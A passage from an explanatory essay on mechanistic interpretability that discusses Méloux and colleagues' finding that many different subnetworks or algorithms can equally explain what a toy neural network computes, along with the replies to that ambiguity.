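These counts somewhat overstate the ambiguity, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network can contain two working copies of the same calculation, and then both compute XOR. The finding that two different algorithms both passed a perfect replacement test is stronger evidence of ambiguity.

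XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases to test. When a network of fixed size had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, but only up to about four gates. Something similar happens when the student widens the training range, because fewer models can meet more varied requirements.

One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway that normally does nothing, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanation was still useful for prediction and control. This answer is adequate for an engineer who will use only the interventions already tested, but predicting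 the effect of an untested intervention raises the extrapolation problem again, with interventions in place of inputs.

Another reply is to tighten the criteria. Preferring the smallest subnetwork still left more than one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state, including the parts it leaves out, and checking it by several independent methods. These requirements would eliminate some of the 85 subnetworks, but nobody has shown that they would leave exactly one.

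The problem may also shrink in large networks trained on rich data. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear has to show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 subnetworks that performed the same function as those layers.
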